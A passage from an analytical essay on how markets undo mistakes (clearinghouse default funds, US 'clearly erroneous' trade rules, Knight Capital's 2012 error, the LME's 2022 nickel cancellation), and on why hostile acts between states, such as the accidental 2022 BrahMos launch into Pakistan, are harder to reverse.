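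The same few large banks are clearinghouse members, pay into the default funds and bid in the auctions. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (Faruqui, Huang and Takats, 2018) warns of "destabilising feedback loops" that could develop between banks and clearinghouses, and calls for regulators to consider the two together. *Central clearing* (Domanski, Gambacorta and Picillo, 2015) describes how large losses at some members might use up a clearinghouse's cash and agreed credit lines, leaving it to call on the remaining members.

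A central bank can help at this point by acting as lender of last resort, lending to a sound institution that cannot raise cash anywhere else. A clearinghouse may hold plenty of government bonds as margin but be unable to sell them by the afternoon, when it has to pay the winners. The central bank can lend against the bonds, and the clearinghouse repays the loan after selling them. In the United States, the Federal Reserve has had legal authority since 2010 to lend to major clearinghouses in unusual circumstances. Such a loan solves a shortage of cash, but if the margin and the default fund are too small to cover the losses, it only postpones the question of who will pay, as it did in Hong Kong.

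### Tests of the system, and what comes after the fund

Clearinghouses today hold far more than Hong Kong's guarantor did. The Bank of England tested British clearinghouses against a scenario in which share prices fell 16 per cent in London and 13 per cent in New York within two days, commodity prices dropped sharply, and each clearinghouse lost the two members whose failure would cost it most. The Bank rated the scenario a once-in-3,500 event by historical standards. Every clearinghouse covered its losses with money already collected. The largest share of a default fund used was 19 per cent, at ICE Clear Europe, which clears oil and gas contracts.

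When the Bank added the cost of selling large positions in thin markets, which had been the problem with Aas's position, the share of the fund used rose from 19 to 39 per cent at ICE Clear Europe, and from 12 to 53 per cent at LME Clear, which clears metals. The money was still enough to cover the losses. The Bank also ran about 1,000 severe scenarios, and fewer than ten exhausted what any clearinghouse had collected in advance. These results depend on the Bank's models of how prices move together, and Nasdaq Clearing had also relied on an assumption of that kind.

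The Bank assumed that clients of a failed member could not move their positions to another member, so the clearinghouse had to sell those too. If all of ICE Clear Europe's clients could have moved, its own capital would have covered the loss, and the other members would have paid nothing. A drill in November 2025 suggests that the Bank's assumption is realistic. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation* (2026) describes how 38 clearinghouses practised for the failure of the same fictional member. Participants found it difficult to move clients in the time allowed, partly because a bank must run money-laundering checks on new customers. Some members put that work aside to take part in compulsory auctions, and several clearinghouses wanted the same specialist traders at once.

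The industry's own summary was more positive. Bulusu (2026), in *CCP Global simulated default exercise points to resilience of clearing members*, reported that 35 of 36 clearinghouses had hedged or closed out the fictional member's positions. But most clearinghouses used that day's market prices instead of the prices expected after a major bank's collapse, and some gave the member an unrealistically simple portfolio.

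If a loss exceeds the fund and the extra payments, the clearinghouse or the public authorities have to impose the remainder on someone. One method is to pay the winning traders less than they are owed. Suppose the loss in the earlier example had been 150 instead of 100, the other members' shares of the fund came to 40, and they paid a further 20 on demand. The waterfall then covers 60 + 10 + 5 + 40 + 20 = 135, leaving a shortfall of 15. If the traders who gained during those days are owed 150 in all, the clearinghouse can cut each payment by a tenth, so someone owed 20 receives 18. Some crypto exchanges close winning positions automatically instead.

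A clearinghouse can also end some contracts early, a smaller version of what the Hong Kong futures exchange had proposed. The brokers' warning of 1987 applies here too, since a firm that used the contract as protection loses it in the middle of a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, through which national financial authorities coordinate, concluded that every tool of this kind has drawbacks and recommended that authorities have several available (FSB, 2024). According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), researchers have studied margins and auctions in detail but have hardly analysed this last stage.

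Authorities are unevenly prepared for a clearinghouse to fail. The FSB's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026) covers 14 clearinghouses that matter to the financial system of more than one country. The authorities who would handle a failure reported having special tools to do so for ten of them, and having held a crisis exercise for nearly half. Some authorities plan to use temporary public money and recover it afterwards, much as Hong Kong did. A few reported possible gaps in covering losses not caused by a member's default.

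### Allies and guarantors

A clearinghouse first covers a default with the failed member's own collateral, which has almost no equivalent between states. Apart from rare arrangements such as the escrow account between Iran and the United States, rivals do not deposit anything with a neutral guarantor against the harm they might do each other. They would also struggle to agree on an amount. A clearinghouse can calculate how much collateral a member owes because the market prices its positions every day, but no market prices the damage a mistaken missile might do. The guarantor would also have to be able to keep a powerful state's deposit over its objections.

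The auctions have no counterpart in rivalry between states either. LCH.Clearnet could pass Lehman's swaps to other banks because a swap is worth about the same to any of them. If one state shoots down another's aircraft, no third party can take over the dispute and end it.

An alliance resembles a default fund in that each member promises to bear part of the cost if someone attacks another, but promises to fight do not cancel as debts do. If A and B owe each other 100, neither has to pay anything, but if they promise to defend each other, both promises stand, and a war that involves one now involves the other. If B has made the same promise to C, a dispute on C's border can draw in A, which may have no interest in it.

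Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call this problem chain-ganging. Like a prisoner on a chain gang, a state bound to an ally it needs for its own security can be dragged into war by that ally's recklessness. The standard case is 1914, when a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in Russia, Germany and France within days. The opposite error is buck-passing, in which each state leaves the burden of resisting an aggressor to the others, as the European powers did in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder argue that where several great powers compete, which error states make depends on whether leaders believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage. If attackers seem to have it, leaders fear that an ally could fall before help arrives, so they commit early and unconditionally.

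Their theory rests mainly on two European crises, so it offers limited guidance on other places and weapons. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applies it to US allies in Asia and expects them to have less room to hedge as rivalry with China grows. If automated weapons made leaders believe that whoever strikes first wins, the theory would predict tighter commitments between allies. A state might even write its promise to an ally into the instructions of an automated system that reliably follows them. The system would then act before any minister had asked what the ally had done to provoke the attack.

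Many scholars see alliances as a protection against war, because an attacker that expects to fight several states may decide not to attack. Huang's thesis on how extra allies affect deterrence contrasts this view with the worry about chain-ganging, in which alliances drag their members into war. Huang adds that having many allies is not enough, and describes how shallow or conditional pledges failed to deter Berlin because no ally was both willing and able to intervene. Deterrence therefore needs the firm commitments that make chain-ganging more likely.

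The statistical evidence slightly favours the view that alliance blocs make war more likely. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* compared the major powers' alliances with their wars between 1816 and 1965 and found that war was more likely when alliances had clustered into two blocs. But states also look for allies when they already expect a war, so the correlation can't show whether the alliances led to war or the expectation of war led to the alliances. It also doesn't count attacks that were deterred because the target had allies.

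A deterrent works on a government that is still deciding whether to attack, so even a successful one is not a backstop. It has no effect on a defence system that has mistaken a transport aircraft for an incoming strike. Once that system has fired, the number of states involved depends on what allies have promised each other. An ally can still refuse to help unless its partner holds back, if there is time for them to talk.

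## Cancelling trades after they are made

A clearinghouse makes sure that the winning side of a trade gets paid. If the exchange cancels the trade, the winner loses the gain, because the exchange treats the trade as if it had never happened.

In the United States, the exchange where a trade took place usually decides whether to cancel it. For trades in listed shares made elsewhere, such as inside a broker's private system, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) decides. FINRA is a private body through which the industry regulates its own brokers. The SEC does not normally rule on individual trades, but it has approved the rules that let the exchanges and FINRA cancel a trade if its price was "clearly erroneous".

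### The American test

The SEC approved the core of the present test in September 2010, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010). The exchange measures how far the disputed price was from a reference price, usually the last price at which the share sold on any market before the disputed trade. The threshold is 10 per cent for a share that costs $25 or less, 5 per cent for one between $25 and $50, and 3 per cent for one above $50. These thresholds double before the market opens and after it closes.

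If a share last sold for $40 and a clerk mistakenly sells some at $37, the exchange can cancel the sale because the price is 7.5 per cent too low. A mistaken sale at $38.50 would stand, however obvious the mistake. The SEC explained that exchanges had traditionally cancelled a trade only if its price was so far from the market that "the parties should have been on notice" of a possible error. Unlike someone who pays $38.50 for a $40 share, someone who pays $20 has reason to suspect a mistake, so cancelling the trade takes away a gain that was never very secure.

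The threshold for cancelling trades rises with the number of stocks involved. If five to nineteen stocks trade at suspicious prices within five minutes, the threshold is 10 per cent for all of them, and for twenty or more it is 30 per cent. A likely reason is that when dozens of stocks fall together, investors may have changed their minds. The Investment Company Institute, which represents American funds, warned that a trader who wanted the higher threshold could cause a bad trade in one more stock and move the whole event into the 30 per cent class. The SEC replied that it would pursue manipulation, and did not change the thresholds.

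An exchange should normally act within about thirty minutes of detecting the problem, because traders cannot manage their risks until they know what they own. It may depart from the percentage thresholds if its own systems have malfunctioned, but not because a trader's system has. The order also removed "extraordinary market conditions" as a reason for cancelling trades outside the thresholds.

These rules began as a pilot, and by the time they became permanent the exchanges needed them much less. The moving price bands of Limit Up-Limit Down now block most absurd trades before they happen. In September 2022 the SEC approved a proposal by the exchange Cboe BZX to keep the test permanently but restrict its use in regular trading hours. FINRA (2022) filed a matching change, to start on 1 October. FINRA had decided to "largely eliminate" reviews during market hours, according to Findknowdo's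 *FINRA Proposes to Finalize Clearly Erroneous Transactions Rule*.

Exchanges can still review daytime trades in a few situations, mostly when the price bands are unreliable. A circular from MIAX Pearl Equities (2022), an American exchange, gives the example of a stock split. If a company splits each of its $40 shares in two, each new share is worth about $20. A band based on the old price would permit trades at twice the right price. An officer of the exchange can then decide that the reference price was wrong, set a new one, and cancel trades too far from it.

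MIAX Pearl's filing *SR-PEARL-2025-26* (2025) also uses the old percentages to help set a "trading collar", which prevents an incoming order from executing too far from the market. Several firms asked for this kind of solution in 2010. The trading firm GETCO told the SEC that price limits like those in futures markets "would virtually eliminate clearly erroneous trades". The SEC and the exchanges have since accepted that view, at least for daytime trading in listed shares, and now cancel trades mainly where prevention has failed.

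### Sixty per cent in May 2010

The 30 per cent class did not yet exist on the afternoon of the 2010 crash. The threshold for any event involving five or more securities was 10 per cent, but exchanges could choose a higher one. SEC chairman Mary Schapiro testified that officials from all the equity markets agreed on 60 per cent as trading closed, measured from each security's last trade at or before 2:40 pm. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* reports a total of 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. Many were in exchange-traded funds. Several options exchanges cancelled some of their own trades the next day.

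The cut-off treated nearly identical trades differently. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $16, exactly 60 per cent below, got the share back, while one who had sold the same share for $16.10 lost $23.90. Both prices were far outside the ordinary 10 per cent threshold for an event of that size. Neither investor could have known what the cut-off would be, because the exchanges set it after the trades.

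The SEC criticised the exchanges for choosing the percentage in a way that was not clear or transparent, and noted reports that this had added to the confusion. BATS, one of the exchanges, said the exchanges had needed time to agree on the percentage. The delay mattered because fear of cancelled trades was one reason market makers held back that afternoon.

There was still a case for a high threshold. By the regulators' preliminary count, exchanges would have cancelled roughly five times as many trades if the threshold had been 10 per cent. In some of those trades, people bought when almost nobody else would, which helped prices to recover. If exchanges always cancelled such trades, fewer people would make them in the next crash. But this argument supports a high threshold that traders know in advance, and in 2010 they didn't know it.

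### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The new rules had their main test on the morning of 1 August 2012, when one of Knight Capital's programs flooded the market with unintended orders. Knight, a broker and market maker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The best account of the error is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had to install new code on eight servers to prepare for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that marker, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg.

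Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and sent them to the market. It originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. With the counter moved, the function kept sending small orders after the customer's order was complete. It generated millions of orders from 212 customer orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares.

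Knight had chances to catch the error. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. In about 45 minutes the firm bought $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others that it mostly did not own. Popper (2012) reported a first estimate of the loss, $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million. The loss wiped out 70 per cent of shareholders' equity, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

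The New York Stock Exchange looked at irregular trading in 140 shares but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose share price had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76. The exchange cancelled trades in the six at prices 30 per cent or more away from the day's opening price, according to NPR, and let all other trades stand.

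This is what the 2010 rules would lead one to expect. The fault was in a trader's system, not the exchange's, so Knight could not ask for special treatment. The event involved far more than twenty stocks, so the 30 per cent threshold applied, and most of Knight's trades were nowhere near that threshold. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the $6.65 billion of positions it had built up. A broker can ruin itself by buying and selling hundreds of millions of shares at slightly bad prices, even if no single trade looks clearly erroneous.

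Schapiro defended the result in a statement that CMS's *SEC* (2012) reprinted, arguing that clear rules about which trades exchanges could cancel had given the marketplace certainty. She later told reporters that the SEC had no concrete plan to change the rules. Knight's successor company agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's claim that Knight had lacked proper safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

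There is a good argument for leaving the loss with Knight, which made the mistake and could most easily have prevented it. But its orders also affected other investors. In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The SEC noted that some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. Most of those trades also stood. An investor who paid 12 per cent too much for a share because Knight's program was bidding up the price could not have the trade cancelled, although the investor's own system had worked properly.

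In July 2010 Knight's general counsel was one of four commenters who urged the SEC to let exchanges adjust the price of an erroneous trade instead of cancelling it. The SEC called the 2010 rule changes a first step and promised to consider more fundamental ones later.

### Nickel, 8 March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME), the world's main market for industrial metals, made a much larger cancellation, of trades that both sides had intended. Its clearinghouse is a sister company, LME Clear. *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (2023), the High Court's judgment on two lawsuits over the cancellation, describes the events.

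Several companies had short positions in nickel, meaning they had sold large amounts for future delivery and would lose money if the price rose. The best known was Tsingshan, a Chinese industrial user of nickel. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the price rose, and companies with short positions had to post more margin. Some bought nickel to close their positions, which pushed the price up further and led to more margin calls. Traders call this a short squeeze.

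On 7 March the price of nickel rose by 69 per cent and closed slightly below $50,000 a tonne. A consultancy that the LME hired to review the crisis found that this was nearly five times as large as any other daily move in twenty years. LME Clear called for about $7.05 billion of margin during the day. Three members missed the first deadline, and two said they were out of cash. An exchange committee met that afternoon and concluded that the war explained the rise, so trading should go on.

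The next morning the price passed $100,000 by 6 a.m. London time. Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, woke at about 5:30 and could find no news to explain the rise. He concluded that the market had become "disorderly", a word that neither the exchange's rules nor the law defines. At 7:24 a colleague sent round a spreadsheet showing that members would have to pay $19.75 billion in margin by 9 a.m. if LME Clear used the current price of about $80,000. The exchange expected at least five members to default, and Chamberlain thought four more were at risk.

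The LME suspended trading at 8:15. At 9:00 Chamberlain and at least 24 other executives met remotely and considered four options for handling the trades already made that day.

| Option | Why the executives rejected or chose it |
|---|---|
| Let the trades stand and use their prices to calculate margin | Several members would probably default, and the prices were not thought meaningful |
| Let the trades stand but calculate margin from the previous day's closing price | LME Clear might hold too little collateral, and members might still default |
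| Let the trades stand at adjusted prices | The parties might never have traded at those prices |
| Cancel the trades | Chosen |

The losing traders later argued hardest for the second option. A spreadsheet circulated near the end of the meeting showed it would have required only $750 million of extra margin. But Adrian Farnham, the chief executive of LME Clear, had already rejected it. If the true price of nickel was well above the previous day's close, the clearinghouse would be guaranteeing contracts without enough collateral to cover them. Other executives thought it inconsistent to use the new prices to settle trades but not to set margin.

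Nobody who spoke could say when orderly trading had stopped. Chamberlain therefore went back to the last point when he trusted the market, the close on 7 March, and cancelled all trades made after midnight. The exchange announced this at 12:05. The cancelled trades were worth about $12 billion.

### The lawsuits and the fine

Elliott, an investment firm, had sold nickel through telephone and electronic dealing between brokers from 4:23 to 8:07 that morning. Jane Street, a trading firm, had sold on the exchange's electronic platform from 1:37 to 8:14. Elliott claimed the cancellation had cost it about $456 million in profit, and Jane Street claimed about $15 million. Both firms objected only to the cancellation, not to the suspension of trading.

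They argued that the LME could cancel trades only when its own systems had malfunctioned, and that it had used the power for an improper purpose, to save its members from default. They complained that the exchange had heard from members who feared margin calls but had not consulted the traders who stood to lose from the cancellation. They also thought Chamberlain had misread the market. In their view, the price was high because companies with short positions urgently needed nickel and were willing to pay whatever was necessary to buy it.

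The dispute is mainly about what makes a price right. If a price is right whenever a willing buyer and a willing seller agree on it, then nickel was worth $80,000 that morning and the LME took away lawful profits. Chamberlain thought a price should have some connection with the supply of and demand for metal. On his view, a price produced by firms rushing to close their own positions did not show what nickel was worth, and LME Clear should not bankrupt its members because of it.

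In November 2023 the High Court ruled for the exchange on every ground. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024 but disagreed with the lower court on some points, as Freshfields' *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims* (2024) explains. The High Court had held that Elliott's trades were not "possessions" protected by human rights law, because LME Clear had not yet processed them. The Court of Appeal held that they were, since everyone involved was committed to them. But Elliott had always held them subject to the risk of a lawful cancellation, so losing them did not breach its rights. The judges thought the emergency left no time for more consultation than the exchange had offered in its suspension notice, which had warned that it might reverse the morning's trades, and they concluded that the LME had "effectively no choice".

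The Supreme Court refused Elliott permission to appeal in January 2025. Three other groups of trading firms that had also sued for damages then dropped their claims, according to the LME's *Judicial review* page.

Two months later the exchange's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined the LME £9,245,900. The *Final Notice* (2025) explains the reasons for the fine and gives a less flattering account of that night. This was the FCA's first enforcement action against a British investment exchange, and the fine would have been £13.2 million if the LME had not settled early.

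Price bands on the LME's trading platform automatically rejected orders too far from the current price. The law required controls of this kind to protect the market from any sudden movement, but staff used them to catch typing errors. When traders confirmed that they wanted to buy at the higher price, staff tried to let the trade through. At 4:49 a.m. the small team on duty in Hong Kong, under pressure from traders whose orders kept being rejected, switched off the nickel bands. Over the next 55 minutes the price rose from $60,000 to $70,000, and 24 minutes later it had reached $101,365.

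Nobody told the senior managers that the price bands were off, and they found out only on about 9 March, the day after the cancellation. So when Chamberlain judged that the price no longer reflected reality, he did not know that his exchange had removed the mechanism meant to slow price movements.

The FCA found that the price had risen further and faster than it could have with the bands working as designed. In its reply to the fine, quoted in Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), the LME stressed that the FCA had not found that the bands could have prevented the disorder. Both statements can be true, because working bands would have slowed the rise and given managers in London more time to wake up, but the companies with short positions would still have needed to buy nickel. The FCA thought that large private contracts, which the exchange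 could not see, were the biggest cause of the price swings.

The court rulings are also compatible with the fine, because the judges considered whether cancelling was lawful given the situation at nine in the morning, while the regulator considered how the exchange had got into that situation. But the exchange bore some responsibility for the crisis in which it had "effectively no choice", and the traders whose profits it cancelled lost far more than the exchange paid in its fine. The LME has since limited daily price moves to 15 per cent of the previous close, so, as with American shares, there should be fewer trades to cancel.

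### What cancellation leaves behind

Cancelling a trade erases one contract, but the parties have usually done other things because of it. Suppose a trader sells 100 tonnes of nickel in London at $80,000 a tonne and at the same moment buys 100 tonnes in Shanghai at $60,000. If nickel falls by $10,000 a tonne in both markets, the trader loses $1 million in Shanghai but makes it back in London, and keeps the gap between the two prices as profit. But if the London exchange cancels the sale, the trader is left with 100 tonnes bought at $60,000 and nothing to offset a fall in price. The trader would lose $1.2 million if the price returned to $48,000, despite having set up the trades to avoid betting on the price of nickel.

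GETCO warned the SEC in 2010 that when traders don't know which trades will stand, they trade less until they find out, or rush to buy protection against positions they may not have, and that either response can make an unstable market worse. Four of the firms that wrote to the SEC that year preferred adjusting prices to cancelling trades, because an adjusted trade still exists. In the nickel example, if the LME had changed the London price to $50,000 instead of cancelling, the trader would have lost the expected profit and another $1 million, but the loss would have been limited. The LME's objection to adjustment also has merit, because adjustment would force a trader who agreed to sell at $80,000 to sell at $50,000.

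Cancelling the trades also put some buyers back in positions they had paid to leave. A company that had bought nickel at $90,000 a tonne that morning to close its short position got its money back, but it was short again and still had to close the position.

Cancelling trades does not undo decisions people made because they believed the price. A manufacturer that saw nickel at $100,000 might have postponed an order for steel, and a fund might have sold shares to raise cash for the next margin call. The LME had no record of such decisions and could not reverse them. It also let the trades of 7 March stand, so companies that gave up and bought nickel that day, at up to $55,000, kept their losses, while those that held on until the next morning had their purchases cancelled. The nickel market stayed shut until 16 March and did not reopen in Asian trading hours for a year.

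When an exchange cancels trades to undo a typing error, most people find it fair that the other side loses its gain, because the gain was an accident and the loser would otherwise pay heavily for a slip. Elliott, by contrast, had sold to willing buyers in an open market, and its gain would have come from companies that had made a bad bet. The LME defended the cancellation by arguing that letting the bet play out would have brought down several members at once, and perhaps the market with them. That is a serious reason, but it means the winners give up their profits to protect everyone else rather than to correct a mistake.

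### Records and consent

An exchange can cancel trades because a futures contract consists of entries in records that the exchange and its clearinghouse keep. At midday on 8 March the LME sent its members files listing trades and ordered them to reverse those trades the same day. It reserved the right to make the changes itself if a member refused. Nobody had to return any metal, because delivery was not due for three months.

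The LME could not cancel contracts outside its own records, such as trades in Shanghai. Much of the short position in nickel was in private two-party deals, which the exchange could not even count. Cancelling a trade requires someone who can change the record and have everyone accept the change. One body does not always have to keep that record, since users of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum agreed to rewrite their shared one in 2016.

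An exchange can carry out a cancellation because it controls the records, but the traders who lose by it have to accept it because they have agreed to the exchange's rules. Neither Elliott nor Jane Street was a member of the LME or had a contract with it, but both dealt through members, and the LME's rules require members to include those rules in every client's contract. One rule provided that "the Exchange may cancel, vary or correct any Agreed Trade or Contract" where it considered this appropriate. The High Court pointed out that the rules are not legislation and have no legal effect by themselves. It held that they bind traders "only because those persons agree to be bound".

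The Court of Appeal stressed that an exchange must use its power to cancel trades lawfully, even against traders who have accepted that power in a contract. European law, which Britain had adopted, requires an exchange to have this power for exceptional cases, and the LME counts as a public authority when it uses it. American exchanges also need the SEC's approval for their cancellation rules. So traders accept the rule before they know whether it will help or hurt them, a court or regulator can check how the exchange has used it, and the state can enforce the result.

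Few of the things rival states do to each other exist only as entries in a record. A frozen bank balance comes close, because the bank can easily restore it, but the bank answers to the government that ordered the freeze. It is also hard to see how anyone would get both states to accept a cancellation rule in advance. The LME could insist on one because it controlled entry to its market, and Elliott had to accept the rule if it wanted to trade there. Two hostile states need nobody's permission to confront each other, so nobody can require them to accept such a rule first.

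## Losses that can be made good and harm that cannot

Even if two hostile states accepted a cancellation rule, it would help only with acts that leave something to give back, as a mistaken trade always does. If A sells B a share for $10 less than it is worth, A loses $10 and B gains $10. Cancelling the trade can return the $10 because B has it and the exchange can identify B.

Now suppose that A and B are states, and A's missile destroys an empty radar station that B built for $10 million. B has lost $10 million, but A has gained nothing, so it has nothing to give back. A can pay for a new station, but that only moves the loss from B to A. Together the two states are still $10 million worse off than before the launch.

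A mistaken strike therefore destroys wealth, whereas a mistaken trade only transfers it. This makes the strike harder to repair, even when everything destroyed has a price. To reverse the trade, B gives up a windfall it held for an hour. To compensate for the strike, A has to pay out of what it already owned, and it may not admit that it did anything wrong. If the strike killed the radar station's crew, no payment would bring them back.

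Some market losses only move money from one party to another, while others do lasting harm. Most of what Knight Capital lost in 2012 went to the traders on the other side of its orders, and an exchange could in principle have sent it back. But when a firm closes, its staff take other jobs and its customers go elsewhere, and returning the money a year later would not bring them together again. A long financial crisis does this to many firms. If banks stop lending and a sound factory shuts for two years, nobody receives the goods it would have made. Its workers may find jobs afterwards, but they cannot get the two years back, and some will have lost their homes by then. The crash of May 2010 lasted about half an hour, too short a time to do much harm of this sort.

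### Measures a state can take back

States can take hostile measures that destroy little at first and that they can later withdraw. The table ranks some of them roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Measure | What comes back when the state relents | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming a satellite's signal | The signal, at once | Messages that arrived too late, such as a storm warning |
| Freezing a bank balance | The money | Deals the owner could not make without it |
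| Trade sanctions or a naval blockade | The right to ship goods | Bankrupt businesses, customers who found other suppliers, people who went without medicine |
| Encrypting an opponent's data | The data, if the key still works | Whatever went wrong while the computers were down |
| Wrecking machinery or empty buildings | Nothing, though someone can pay for new ones | The output lost until then |
| Killing people | Nothing | The dead |

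The order is rough because duration can matter more than the type of measure. A blockade that lasts a week mostly causes delays, but one that lasts three years can kill more people than a missile. In every row, the state can stop what it is doing but cannot recover the time that has passed, and a trading halt has the same limit.

Cyberattacks are the one kind of attack that people have tried to make reversible by design. *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (Rowe, 2010) describes four ways to do it. An attacker can encrypt a victim's programs or data and hand over the key once the fighting ends. It can also scramble a system and record the steps so that it can undo them later. For example, if it swaps two blocks of code, adds 13 to every byte and appends two bytes, it can later delete those two bytes, subtract 13 and swap the blocks back. It can intercept messages and deliver them later, perhaps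 blocking only the orders that go down a chain of command and letting reports go up. Or it can make a working computer display false error messages, then repair the harm by telling the victim that the messages were false.

Rowe, who worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, saw legal and practical advantages in reversible cyberattacks. The laws of war forbid disproportionate harm to civilians, and an attacker that finds it has done too much harm can partly undo it before the war ends. It may also owe less in reparations. In C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018), the researcher Max Smeets added that reversible attacks have coercive value. The victim can still get its data back, which presumably gives it a reason to concede.

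Rowe also acknowledged that such attacks cannot always be reversed. If a computer controls a hospital patient's respirator and an attack delays it, the patient can die, and the key is then useless. The victim may disconnect from the internet, which stops the attacker from reaching its systems to repair them, or it may load the wrong backup and make the damage permanent. Repair is easier if the victim knows who attacked it, since the attacker knows best how to reverse the attack, but attackers usually prefer to hide.

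Rowe's example is the cyberattacks on Georgia that accompanied a Russian invasion in August 2008. They mostly flooded government, news and business websites with traffic, and the sites were fairly easy to repair afterwards. But during the attacks the government could not tell its citizens what to do, and that harm was permanent. Rowe also thought the attacks would probably have continued for some time even if Georgia had surrendered halfway through, because the attackers had coordinated them mainly in advance.

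A reversible attack leaves the means of repair with the enemy rather than with a third party such as an exchange. If an enemy has encrypted a state's data, the state can only hope that the enemy keeps its word and still has the key.

Experts disagree about how lasting the effects of cyberattacks usually are. RAND (2009), an American research organisation, argued that permanent effects are hard to produce. Carvelli, writing in a US military journal, took Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, as an example of irreversible damage that spread well beyond its target. The two views may concern different kinds of damage. Victims can usually restore corrupted data from a copy, but restoring software does not repair a machine that a worm has physically damaged. The machine can still be replaced, so "irreversible" is a strong word even for physical damage.

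### Seven minutes in March 2022

On 9 March 2022, the day after the London Metal Exchange cancelled its nickel trades, the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. The BrahMos is a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) gives the fullest early reconstruction. Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 6:43 p.m. local time, about 100 kilometres inside India. It crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near Mian Channu at 6:50, after flying 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace. It damaged civilian property but hurt nobody.

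India apparently had no way to stop the missile, because the BrahMos does not seem to have a self-destruct mechanism. Pakistan did not try to shoot it down, and its officials said they have different measures in peacetime and in war. To prevent further launches, India's air force moved to shut down its missile systems, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). This move did not affect the missile already in the air, and it could not reassure Pakistan because India told nobody there about it. Pakistan reportedly grounded military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and kept front-line bases on high alert until 14 March.

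The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistani officials said India did not use it, and Bloomberg's sources agreed. Christopher Clary, a political scientist who studies the region, argued in War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* that India's silence appeared to breach a 1991 agreement. The agreement requires each side to investigate accidental violations of the other's airspace promptly and to inform the other air force of the results "without delay". Pakistan's military briefed the press on 10 March.

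India first admitted on 11 March that it had fired a missile into Pakistan. Its defence ministry blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and called the accident "deeply regrettable", as quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The next day, Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation (*Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile*, 2022). Pakistan then asked the United Nations Security Council to press India for one, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan urges UNSC to press India on holding joint-probe on missile fiasco* (2022).

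India ran its own inquiry, and its explanation changed. In August the air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them (Janes, 2022). In a later court filing, the air force said that the missile's combat connectors had remained plugged into a junction box when a convoy set out, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*. Both accounts are India's, and one of the dismissed officers went to court over his dismissal. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that India also had a commercial reason to prefer human error to a fault in the missile, because it had agreed in January to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million.

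It is less clear why Pakistan held back. Bloomberg's sources said it had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but stopped because an initial assessment suggested something was amiss. Neither country's military answered Bloomberg's questions. Pakistan's military publicly described the Indian missile as "certainly unarmed" and did not attribute any intention to India, according to the Stimson Center's *Political incentives will determine the next India-Pakistan missile agreement*. Bloomberg's sources differed slightly, saying that the missile did not explode because it never reached its target and so never armed itself.

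Kimball (2022) noted in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that the missile came alone, on a quiet evening, and hit neither a military target nor any civilians. Clary contrasted this with the 2019 crisis, when the two air forces exchanged strikes and India reportedly threatened a missile attack unless Pakistan returned a captured pilot. A stray missile that week would have looked like India carrying out its threat. In May 2025 the two countries did fire missiles at each other, so Pakistan may be slower to assume an accident next time.

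The people who chose restraint in Pakistan thought the event looked odd. It is unclear whether a faithful delegate would have done the same. If its commanders had set it to answer any missile that crossed the border, it could have fired before anyone saw from the crash site that the missile had done little damage. It might also have relied on a mistaken track. Pakistan first detected the missile near Sirsa, but Indian officials said it was launched near Ambala, about 175 kilometres away.

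India's government later told a Delhi court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation*. It was defending the dismissals, so it had a reason to stress the danger. It also put the cost of the accident at 240 million rupees, or roughly $3 million, according to Firstpost's *Accidental firing of BrahMos missile into Pakistan cost India Rs 24 crore* (2023). That sum did not include the damage to relations with Pakistan, which the government mentioned separately.

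### Destroying a missile after launch

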